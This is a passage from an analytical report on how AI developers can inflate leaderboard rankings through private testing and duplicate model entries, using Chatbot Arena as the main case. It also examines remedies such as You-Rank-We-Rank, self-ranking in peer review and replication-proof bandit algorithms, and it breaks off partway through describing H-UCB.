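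Some theory supports this view. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the sender designs each experiment in light of earlier results and chooses which outcomes to reveal. The receiver suspects selection, so it is harder to persuade than when experiments are public. The sender therefore has to produce better evidence, and the receiver ends up with better information. Henry similarly finds that the extra research a sender does to prove its honesty can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. Henry finds compulsory disclosure more attractive when the sender does withhold evidence.

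Both results assume that the receiver understands the sender's incentives and demands stronger proof. A buyer who accepts a leaderboard's top ranking without question puts no such pressure on developers.

Selected evidence can be more informative than a random sample of the same size. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of results drawn at random. Which set is more informative depends on how the random errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the highest results are more informative to a reader who knows the size of the pool.

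A single Arena test with 3,000 votes has a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest of ten such scores for identical versions is about 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of only 3.7 points. A reader who knows that there were ten tests can subtract the 10 points and get a more precise estimate than a single test gives. The average of all ten scores would be more precise still, with a standard error of 2 points. If errors have a long upper tail, however, the corrected highest score can be less precise than a single test, because the highest result is more likely to be an extreme fluke.

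Arena's readers cannot make this correction, because they do not know how many versions a developer tested. Private testing is useful because it lets developers learn from their results in private, and they could still do so if the number of tests were published after the product's release.

### Arena's rules since 2024

Arena has allowed private tests throughout, but has changed how it describes them and labels the resulting scores. Its rules for testing unreleased models date from 1 March 2024. In its 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants. This suggests the earlier text had not made that clear, which partly supports the researchers' complaint that only some developers knew they could do so.

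Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The threshold of ten is close to the 12 versions at which, in the calculation above, old votes begin to do more harm than good. But Arena did not say that it would drop the old votes.

By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* included the promised sentence about multiple variants, with the qualification "subject to our system's constraints". The policy also let developers withdraw an unreleased model before its test ended.

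Arena introduced the label on 18 September 2025 under the name "preliminary". According to Arena's changelog, it applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tried, which makes the rule broader than the one Arena had promised. The rule is also vaguer, because the label stays until a model has "enough" fresh votes, and Arena doesn't specify how many.

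Arena's April 2026 policy kept these terms, and so does the newest text. The table compares that text with Singh and colleagues' five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's newest policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every result and allow no retraction | Results for unreleased versions stay private, and developers can withdraw them |
| Set a public limit on private tests, such as three at once | No number, only the limits of Arena's system |
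| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Give more votes to the pairs with the most uncertain results | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these. The list was an improvement, since Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had silently removed 205 of 243 public models while listing only 47 as retired. On private testing, Arena chose to warn readers about scores instead of restricting developers. Readers can see from the "preliminary" label that a score may change, but not how many versions the developer tested.

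Arena could go further with the data it has, because it can drop a model's early votes. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason, so this may have had nothing to do with selection.

### Why an evaluator might avoid strict rules

Arena earns part of its revenue from the companies it ranks and relies on them for new models. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena explains that previews of unreleased models encourage visitors to take part, which brings in votes for all the models on the site. If a rule drove developers away, Arena would therefore lose votes as well as revenue.

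An evaluator may also spend too little on accuracy because most of the benefit goes to other people. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models an organisation that pays the full cost of improving a benchmark but captures only a fraction of the value to society. If it captures a fifth, it will stop investing when another dollar would still bring five dollars of public benefit. Stricter rules on private testing have the same problem, since most of the buyers who gain from a more reliable ranking pay the evaluator nothing.

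Competition between evaluators can make this worse. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models sellers of financial assets who can get ratings from several agencies and publish the most favourable one. Every agency in the model is honest and right on average, yet the published ratings are too high. They are more inflated for complex assets, because agencies disagree more about these and the seller gains more by choosing among their ratings. Adding agencies gives the seller more ratings to choose from.

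AI developers can similarly choose which benchmarks to advertise. Chatbots are also hard to rate, so evaluators can honestly disagree about which is best. If Arena alone adopted strict rules, a developer could advertise its score from another evaluator instead. Stricter rules would be easier to sustain if several evaluators adopted them together, or if large customers refused to consider scores that came without a full record of tests.

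Studies of real credit ratings also suggest that money influences the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises a study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged the companies it rated and an agency that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

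However, Arena also has an incentive to keep its ranking fair, because losing outsiders' trust would damage its business. Its changes after the 2025 criticism are consistent with this incentive. But concern for reputation protects readers only against problems they can see, and the number of private tests is not public.

Dave and colleagues tried to simulate what happens when an evaluator sells access to the developers it ranks. In this version of their simulated market, developers could pay for extra submissions and for early information about how new benchmarks would weight different skills. Each developer published its best result. Some also had an allowance from a parent company to spend on submissions.

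The researchers compared this market with their standard one in two pairs of runs, with language models making the developers' decisions. The gap between published scores and consumer satisfaction widened by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. Market concentration fell in both pairs but rose on average in 30 runs with simple programmed rules, and neither change was statistically established. Best-of-N selection would be expected to widen the gap, but two pairs of runs are too few to measure by how much. The simulation also assumes the evaluator's lax rules, so it can't show whether dependence on developers' money would lead a real evaluator to adopt them.

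### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects an evaluator's honesty comes from a field experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

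In practice, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. For most plants, even the average reported price of 24,000 rupees was below the estimated cost of the work, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half the plants to a new system with four changes:

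- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported in 29% of audits that a reading met the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the change came from the incentives and not from a better group of auditors. Plants under the new system reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

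Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors could invent a reading, whereas Arena's scores come from visitors' votes. An evaluator like Arena has more discretion over its rules, such as how many private tests to allow and when to drop old votes.

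Still, the experiment suggests a practical check that doesn't depend on the evaluator's goodwill. A second organisation, paid from a common fund, could choose listed models at random and collect new votes on each. If models with many private tests regularly scored lower the second time, readers would know that luck had raised those models' published rankings.

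## Entering copies of a model and asking developers to rank their own

Developers gain an advantage by making more attempts if only their best result counts, even when every result is published. Suppose a developer called North enters three copies of one chatbot on a leaderboard under three names, while another, South, enters its chatbot once. Even if all four scores are public and permanent, North has three chances at first place and can advertise whichever copy does best.

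In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Hays and colleagues worked out when entering copies of a model helps its developer, and designed a ranking rule that removes most of the benefit. In their model of Arena, votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula and every pair of models gets the same number of votes. Each developer gives every leaderboard a weight, and earns that weight if any of its models comes first there.

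### What a copy changes

Entering a copy of a model gives the developer another draw from the same distribution of scores, so the developer can benefit from luck just as it would with an extra private test. With 3,000 votes per entry, for example, the best of five identical entries scores about 7 points too high on average.

A copy also shifts the scores of other models, because each of them has an extra opponent. Hays and colleagues call this the new competitor effect. It is small on a large leaderboard. With 300 models and 30 votes for each pair, for example, every model has 8,970 votes, and a copy adds 30 more. Those extra votes typically move a rival's score by about 0.2 points, while the standard error of that score is 3.7 points.

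The researchers prove that adding one model changes any other model's chance of coming first by at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where *m* is the number of models, *s* is the number of votes per pair, *C* is a constant and *C*<sub>m</sub> depends on the number of models. The effect therefore becomes negligible when there are many models and enough votes for each pair.

In this model, each copy gets its own votes. On a site with a fixed number of visitors, a copy would also take votes from other models. Researchers have designed "replication-proof" rules for allocating tests to address this separate problem.

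### When copying pays

Copying pays for a model that is in a close contest. To make this precise, Hays and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-competitive if it meets two conditions on some group of leaderboards:

- The developer's weights for those leaderboards add up to at least ε.
- On each of them, the model has at least a probability δ of coming first, and there is also at least a probability δ that some other developer comes first.

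They prove (Theorem 3.2) that, for any positive ε and δ, entering one more copy of a competitive model raises the developer's expected payoff if there are enough models and enough votes per pair.

The conditions rule out cases in which entering a copy can't improve a developer's chance of winning. If a model has no chance of winning, its copy has none either, and a developer that is certain to win doesn't need a copy. The conditions also rule out contests with enough votes to determine which model is better. If South's model is really better than North's, it will finish ahead once there are enough votes, however many copies North enters.

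A copy raises North's payoff only when it beats every rival and none of North's other entries does. According to the proof, this adds at least εδ² to the payoff. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, for example, the copy adds at least 0.02, on a scale where winning every leaderboard is worth 1. Copying then benefits North as long as the new competitor effect lowers its payoff by less than that.

One step in the proof overstates this gain. The researchers argue that North's entries tend not to succeed together, because the copies also play each other and one copy's win is another's loss. But the copies also face the same rivals, so an unlucky run for South helps all of them at once.

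A simple case shows the difference. Suppose *n* developers have equally good models. North enters *k* copies, counting the original, and every other developer enters one. Each entry is equally likely to come first, so North's chance is *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1). With ten developers, the chances are:

| North's entries | North's chance of first place | Each rival's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
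| 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 36% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 5% |
| 50 | 85% | 2% |

With two entries, the inequality in the proof implies that North has at least a 19% chance, but the true figure is 18%. Entering a copy still helps, so the example agrees with the theorem's conclusion, but the proof needs a smaller lower bound.

If there are only two developers, three entries give North a 75% chance, the same as three private tests did. If each of the ten developers enters five copies, each developer's chance returns to 10%, but the evaluator has to test 50 entries instead of ten.

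### How You-Rank-We-Rank works

An evaluator could ban copies but would struggle to recognise them. It may have no access to a proprietary model's parameters, and a developer could change them slightly to make a copy look new. Some similar entries are also useful to buyers. For example, Arena lists Claude Opus 4.6 under two effort settings.

Hays and colleagues therefore propose a rule that does not require the evaluator to detect copies. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and it has four steps:

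1. Each developer submits its models in order, from the one it ranks highest to the one it ranks lowest.
2. The evaluator collects votes and fits Bradley–Terry scores as usual.
3. If a model scores higher than one that its developer ranked above it, the evaluator lowers its score to match.
4. The evaluator sorts all models by these corrected scores. Ties between a developer's own models follow the developer's order.

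Written as a formula, the corrected score of model *j* is the lowest fitted score among *j* itself and all the models that its developer ranked above it:

$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_{i} : i = j \text{ or the developer ranked } i \text{ above } j\}$$

Suppose North submits three models in the order A, B, C, and South submits one.

| Model | Fitted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| North A | 1,500 | 1,500 |
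| North B | 1,512 | 1,500 |
| North C | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| South | 1,505 | 1,505 |

North takes first place with B under the ordinary rule, but South comes first under You-Rank-We-Rank because B cannot score higher than A. North could have kept B's 1,512 points by ranking B first, but it had to rank its models before it saw the votes.

This is why copies stop paying. Take again two identical copies with errors of plus or minus 10 points, and suppose North ranks copy 1 above copy 2. The four possible outcomes are equally likely:

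| Error in copy 1 | Error in copy 2 | Error in North's best score, ordinary rule | Error in North's best score, You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| +10 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| −10 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Average** | | **+5** | **0** |

The rules differ only in the third row, where the copy that North ranked lower got a high score by luck. With the cap, North's best score is always the score of the model it ranked first, however many copies it adds below. This is similar to registering one candidate in advance, except that North's other models also stay on the leaderboard.

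### What the rule guarantees

The researchers prove three main results, each with its own assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Entering each distinct model exactly once is almost as good for a developer as any other choice of entries | Many models and many votes per pair |
| The largest error in any model's score does not increase | Every developer's order is correct |
| Submitting a truthful order is almost as good for a developer as submitting any other | Many votes per pair |

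The results on copies and truthfulness also assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that every pair of models gets the same number of votes. The result on copies is qualified with "almost" because a copy can still help slightly through the new competitor effect. This result holds even if the developer ranks its own models in the wrong order.

That result also covers experimental versions, which a rule that averages a developer's tests would discourage. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, North can rank one last, where it cannot lower the score of any other model.

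The accuracy result concerns the largest error on the leaderboard, so the cap can still make an individual score less accurate. Suppose North's two models both have a true score of 1,500, but the one it ranked first happens to score 1,490 while the other scores 1,500. The cap lowers the second model's score to 1,490, which raises that model's error from zero to 10 points but leaves the largest error at 10.

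These reductions disadvantage developers with many similar models, because the cap can lower a score but never raise it. If North enters two equally good models with 3,000 votes each, the lower-ranked one scores 3.6 points too low on average. With five equally good models, the lowest-ranked one scores about 7 points too low. A buyer interested in one of North's lower-ranked models, perhaps because it is cheaper, would see an understated score.

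The truthfulness result is little help when an evaluator most needs it. When every pair of models has many votes, a developer loses almost nothing by ranking its own models truthfully, but copies then bring little benefit, as Hays and colleagues acknowledge.

### When a developer would misreport its order

With fewer votes, a developer may gain by ranking its own models falsely. Hays and colleagues describe a developer with a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open-weight model could win the open-weight leaderboard.

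Suppose North's closed model has a true score of 1,450 points and its open-weight model 1,445, but chance in the voting leaves the closed model with 1,438 and the open-weight model with 1,447. The best rival open-weight model scores 1,444. If North has truthfully ranked its closed model first, the cap lowers its open-weight model to 1,438, and the rival wins. North would have won by falsely ranking its open-weight model first, because that model would have kept its 1,447 points.

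North loses nothing it values by giving the false order, since its closed model had no chance of first place. But the false order harms buyers, because the closed model can never score higher than the weaker open-weight one, however many votes come in.

The researchers propose two fixes. The first applies the cap only where the two models' confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to tell the models apart, the evaluator ignores the developer's order, so the final ranking is correct even if that order was wrong. Entering copies still gains a developer almost nothing, apart from a small extra allowance for the chance that the intervals are wrong.

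This repair limits the damage from a false order, but developers can still have a reason to submit one. In the example, North would still gain by misreporting because the intervals would overlap. Intervals could also keep overlapping for a long time, because all those on the leaderboard have to be right at once. With 300 models and a 5% chance that at least one interval is wrong, the researchers' definition requires margins of about 4.9 standard errors instead of the usual 2. The cap would still apply to two models about 60 points apart after 3,000 votes per model, and to models up to about 20 points apart after 30,000.

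The other repair is to correct scores separately on each leaderboard, using only the models eligible for it. North's closed model is not on the open-weight leaderboard, so an unluckily low score for the closed model cannot lower the open-weight model's score there. With this change, a developer that enters each model once does at least as well by ranking its models truthfully as by ranking them any other way, even with few votes. This is because the developer's best corrected score on any leaderboard belongs to the eligible model it ranked highest, so it wants that model to be its best.

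To make this work, the evaluator has to define the leaderboards itself, for example with filters for price, size or speed. The guarantee does not cover a buyer who goes down the overall table and picks the first affordable model. Two models may also appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards, which could confuse readers.

A developer may also get the order wrong because it does not know which of its models is best. Hays and colleagues suggest using private tests to find out. A developer with a few models needs far fewer votes to compare them than the evaluator needs to rank all the entrants. As with any private test, those votes must not count towards the public score.

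### Simulations with Arena data

To estimate how much copying helps in practice, the researchers treated the scores on Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities. They added one to five copies of one model at a time, then simulated votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. The number of votes per pair matched each leaderboard's actual average. For each model, they recorded how many places its best copy gained.

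Under the ordinary rule, copies helped on every leaderboard, though each further copy helped somewhat less. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and conversations with several turns, each of which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. On these, a single copy moved some models up about eight places on average. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller because it had more votes per pair.

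Models with many close competitors gained the most places, because a small lucky error can rank a copy above several of them. The very best and very worst models gained few places. Moving from second to first counts as only one place in these results, but it may matter more to a developer than moving from 60th to 52nd.

When developers ranked their models correctly under You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain from entering copies was close to zero, even with five copies. Some models in the crowded middle of the ranking still rose by up to about two places because of the new competitor effect.

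The rule also made the rankings more accurate. The researchers counted the pairs of models that each ranking put in the wrong order. You-Rank-We-Rank had fewer on all six leaderboards, often by dozens, and its advantage grew with the number of copies.

To allow for developers' mistakes, the researchers then added random errors to the model qualities they used to rank each developer's models. You-Rank-We-Rank remained more accurate than the ordinary rule at most error levels, and became less accurate only when the errors reversed roughly as many pairs of models as there were models on the leaderboard.

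That requirement is stricter than it may seem. A leaderboard of 300 models has 44,850 pairs, so 300 reversed pairs are less than 1% of the total. If neighbouring models are 2 points apart, as they are on average near the top of Arena's table, errors of 4 to 5 points in the developers' estimates are enough to reverse that many. A developer would need about 6,000 private votes per model to reach that precision on Arena, unless its in-house tests predicted visitors' preferences as well as those votes would.

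The simulations also favour the ordinary rule because simulated votes, unlike real ones, follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. They show what effect entering copies could have, but they are not evidence that developers do this to gain places.

### Models that arrive one at a time

You-Rank-We-Rank assumes that developers submit and rank all their models before voting starts. On a real leaderboard, new models arrive throughout the year. Hays and colleagues point out that North could then enter one copy, look at its score, and rank a new copy above it if the score was disappointing. It could repeat this until a copy scored well by chance.

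With 3,000 votes per entry, one copy in ten scores at least 8 points too high, so North would need ten attempts on average to get such a score. An unlucky copy ranked first would lower the scores of the copies below it, but North would rank the next copy above it, and that copy would keep its own score. If North could also delete old entries, the table would show only the lucky copy. Later votes would gradually correct the inflated score, as they do after private tests.

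The evaluator cannot solve this by making every new entry start at the bottom of its developer's order, because a developer's newest model is often its best and the cap would limit that model's score to those of older models. Hays and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

### Clones in elections

Voting theorists studied copies long before AI leaderboards existed. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to divide Michelle's supporters, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

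Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether one of the group wins or which outsider wins. The ordinary rule, in which each person votes for one candidate, fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes.

Clones have the opposite effect under the Borda rule, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer South's chatbot and 45 prefer North's, so South wins. North then adds a slightly worse version, which every voter ranks just below North's original. The original now gets 2 points from each of its 45 supporters and 1 from each of the other 55 voters, or 145 in total. South's chatbot gets 2 points from each of its 55 supporters, or 110 in total, so it loses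 to North's original.

This matters for Arena because the Bradley–Terry method ranks models in the same order as the Borda rule when every pair gets the same number of votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that adding copies of other developers' models can also change a model's rank.

Unlike the lucky draw that Hays and colleagues study, the Borda effect doesn't require random error, but it does require a version that consistently loses to the original. If voters were evenly split between North's two versions, the original would win 95 comparisons in total and South would win 110, so South would stay ahead.

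Some voting rules are independent of clones, such as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes. Tideman's "ranked pairs" rule, which builds the final order from the most decisive head-to-head results, is another. But such rules normally start from each voter's ranking of all the candidates, whereas an Arena visitor compares two answers.

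Their protection also does not fully extend to near-clones, which are candidates that almost every voter ranks side by side. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that with four or more candidates, neither rule is independent of near-clones in general. In data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small citizen panels, the closer two candidates were to perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the winner. Copies on Arena are near-clones at best, because each collects different votes.

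Some rating methods are designed so that entering copies of a model does not change other models' ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes one and describes an earlier one, Nash averaging, from 2018. Such methods do not by themselves stop a developer from entering two copies and advertising whichever happens to score higher.

A more general result suggests that no voting rule can remove every incentive to enter or withdraw strategically. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) studied elections in which candidates care who wins even if they lose. For example, a party with no chance of winning might withdraw so that its supporters elect the rival it prefers.

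Dutta and colleagues call a voting rule candidate stable if no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing. They also require that a candidate wins if every voter ranks it first. They prove that with at least three potential candidates, any rule that meets both requirements lets a single voter decide the outcome.

You-Rank-We-Rank is consistent with this theorem because its protection is only approximate and because Hays and colleagues assume that a developer cares about its own models' success, not about which rival wins if it loses. A developer that wanted to help one rival against another might still have a reason to enter a model that could not win.

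### Authors who rank their own papers

Self-ranking was first tried in scientific peer review. Large machine-learning conferences receive thousands of papers, reviewers' scores are noisy, and many authors submit several papers at once. In 2021, Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that these authors rank their own papers. The conference would then change the reviewers' scores as little as needed to match that ranking. Su calls this the Isotonic Mechanism.

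Suppose four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and their author considers the third better than the second. The Isotonic Mechanism replaces the conflicting scores of 7 and 4 with their average, giving 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. You-Rank-We-Rank would lower the 7 to 4 instead, giving 8, 4, 4 and 3.

The harsher correction, the cap, removes the incentive to enter copies. In the earlier example with errors of 10 points, averaging would reduce the expected gain from a second copy from 5 points to 2.5, while the cap reduces it to zero. Averaging is instead meant to improve the estimates of all the papers.

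*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* proves that authors do best by ranking their papers truthfully if their total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each paper and is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. This may not hold if a conference accepts every paper above a fixed score, because extra points above the threshold are worth nothing. An author might then rank a safe paper too low to lift a borderline one.

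Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested how well authors can rank their own papers. They collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 of the conference's 6,538 submissions. Authors' top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.50 for their lowest-ranked papers. For 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the top-ranked one.

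Even this modest information made the scores more accurate. To measure the improvement, the researchers adjusted one reviewer's score and compared it with the average of the paper's other reviews. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to commentators, reported that the mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each.

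Authors may also notice qualities that reviewers miss. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that papers authors ranked highest later received twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ones their authors had ranked highest.

Authors in the 2023 experiment knew that their rankings would not affect decisions, so the experiment did not test whether they would be honest when it mattered. Only 59% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it did affect decisions. The experiment also does not show how well AI developers can rank their own models. A developer can run many more tests than an author can, but its leading versions may be much closer in quality than two unrelated papers.

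ICML first used self-rankings in its review process in 2026. It compared reviewers' scores with the adjusted scores and, if the gap was large, alerted the senior reviewers in charge of the paper, who could then check the reviews or recruit another reviewer. In May 2026, Su and colleagues expected to report the results later that year.

The researchers also discuss a risk similar to entering copies of a model. Longer rankings improve the adjusted scores more, so authors might submit extra low-effort papers, perhaps written with AI, to change how the mechanism treats their serious ones. The researchers don't yet have a solution for journals either, where papers arrive one at a time, as models do on Arena.

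### What adoption would require

No public leaderboard appears to have adopted You-Rank-We-Rank. Arena's published method sorts models by their fitted scores alone, so a copy with a lucky score still ranks higher.

An evaluator adopting the rule would have to make self-ranking compulsory. ICML lets authors skip the ranking or declare all their papers equal, and either choice leaves the scores unchanged. On a leaderboard, these options would restore the benefit of copying, since a developer with five copies would decline to rank them. The evaluator would also need a default order for public models that it tests without the developer's cooperation, such as most recent release first.

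Arena would also have to know which entries belong to the same developer, because the cap works only within one developer's list. Otherwise, North could enter a second copy through a subsidiary or business partner and get a second uncapped score. Arena could reduce this risk by requiring companies to declare shared ownership and any model they based their own on.

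## Dividing a limited number of tests among developers

Each extra version a developer enters gives it another chance at a lucky score. If the evaluator divides tests equally among versions, the developer also gets more tests, which leaves fewer for other developers because votes are scarce. Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026, but a new model starts with none, and reliably separating two models that are 2 points apart takes about 240,000 votes for each.

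Suppose ten developers share 30,000 votes. Each vote compares two models, so there are 60,000 places to fill, and every version is equally likely to fill each one.

| | Every developer enters one version | North enters five, the others one |
|---|---|---|
| North's places | 6,000 (10%) | 21,430 (36%) |
| Each rival's places | 6,000 (10%) | 4,290 (7%) |
| Standard error of a rival's score | 4.5 points | 5.3 points |

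North's extra versions make its rivals' scores less precise. North also gets more of the visitors' questions, because Arena shares conversation data with developers that test unreleased models.

### Who received Arena's votes and prompts

Singh and colleagues began their study after noticing that Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from Cohere, seemed to appear on Arena less often than proprietary models. They later found that Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three, though they don't say what total these percentages refer to. The share grew by a factor of 3.3, about what one would expect if Arena allotted tests per version.

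They also estimated sampling rates, the percentage of a day's battles in which a model appears. Between January and March 2025, the highest daily rate for any one of a developer's models ranged from 3.3% for the start-up Reka to 34% for Google and OpenAI.

These figures are based on small counts. Reka's model appeared in 5 of the 151 battles that the researchers' script opened that day, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 34 of 100. The highest of many noisy rates also tends to be too high, as does the best of several test scores. Google and OpenAI had more models in the sample than Reka, so they had more chances to get a high rate by luck. But chance cannot plausibly explain a tenfold difference.

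Private variants took up much of the traffic on some days. On 31 January 2025, two unreleased Google models, codenamed "enigma" and "goblin", filled 88 of the 304 places in 152 battles. Cohere's four private text variants peaked at between 7% and 11% of a day's battles, compared with about 4% for its two public Aya Expanse models. Singh and colleagues explain that Arena showed new models more often and counted every private variant as new. Testing more variants therefore left fewer votes for public models.

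Over a longer period, the researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, whose licences allow freer use, received 8.9%. These are shares of battles, and some developers can't see all the prompts from theirs. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt, but if another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample.

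In its 2025 reply, Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The researchers' own figures for the two categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides roughly agree on the total. The researchers counted 243 public models, which implies that 119 were proprietary. By those counts, the average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one.

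Arena did not deny that it showed some models more often. It said it favoured the best models, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest labs often had several of them. It also said larger labs submit more models because they develop more. The first explanation fits a leading public model better than an unreleased variant whose quality Arena is still measuring. The second is plausible, but it describes the effect in the table above, and the effect remains.

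### Arena's current sampling rules

After the criticism, The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Arena was reviewing proposals for a fairer way to choose which models visitors see. The newest policy text from Arena sets these rules:

- Every battle includes at least one public model.
- At least 20% of battles are between public models only.
- Each public model "typically" has the same chance of selection, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience.

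Under the first two rules, private variants can appear in at most 80% of battles and fill one of the two places in each, so they can take at most 40% of all places. This protects public models as a group, but the policy sets no limit per developer, so a company with most of the private variants could receive most of that 40%.

If every public model has an equal chance of being selected for a test, so does every version of the same model. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text, vision, document and code leaderboards under two effort settings, "high" and "max". If Arena selects each setting at the usual rate, Anthropic gets twice as many votes and conversations for that model as it would with one setting.

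Arena weights votes so that showing some models more often than others doesn't bias the scores. But a rarely shown model gets fewer votes, so its score is less precise, and its developer sees fewer conversations.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to adopt a rule that its own founders proposed in 2024, which selects a pair of models more often if another vote would reduce uncertainty more:

$$\Pr(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

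Here *n* is the number of votes on the pair and *v* is the estimated variance of its results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. This rule would help neglected models, but it would not discourage copying, because a new copy has no votes. Its results would be highly uncertain, so it would receive many votes.

### Why a standard algorithm rewards copies

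Researchers study how to divide tests using a model called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player chooses one machine at a time from several whose average payouts are unknown. Trying each machine more often reveals which is best, but every play on a poor one costs money. Regret is the expected total loss compared with always playing the best machine.

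For an AI evaluator, each version is a machine, and a satisfied visitor is a payout. A standard algorithm, UCB1, gives every version an index and tests whichever has the highest:

$$\text{average success rate so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where *t* is the number of the current test and *n* is how often the algorithm has already tested that version. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a version collects tests and grows slowly while the algorithm tests others, so even a version with a poor record gets another try from time to time.

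UCB1 doesn't account for who owns each version, so it gives every copy its own bonus. Suppose South's only version satisfies 90% of visitors and North's satisfies 50%. The table shows roughly how UCB1 would divide 10,000 tests, assuming each version's average stays close to its true rate.

| Copies North enters | Tests per copy | North's total | Satisfied visitors lost (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
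| 1 | 94 | 94 | 38 |
| 10 | 93 | 930 | 372 |
| 100 | 77 | 7,700 | 3,080 |

With 100 copies, North receives most of the tests even though its product is much worse. In *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) prove that under UCB1 a developer can always gain by adding more copies. They assume that developers earn a share of the payouts from their own entries, as video creators and advertisers do on online platforms. A developer can gain by copying its whole set of versions, so it needs no information about its rivals or even about its own versions.

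In simulations with five developers, the weakest developer gained more from copying its own version than the strongest did. The best version already receives most of the tests, so copies of it add little.

### How H-UCB chooses a developer first

A simple remedy is to pick a developer at random for each test and then use any bandit algorithm to choose among its versions. Developers cannot raise their chance of selection by submitting copies, but North would receive half the tests forever. In the example, that would mean 2,000 fewer satisfied visitors over 10,000 tests.

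Shin and colleagues reduce this loss with an algorithm called Hierarchical UCB, or H-UCB. For each test it does the following:

1. It calculates an index for each developer, using the average success rate and total number of tests across all of that developer's versions. It picks the developer with the highest index.
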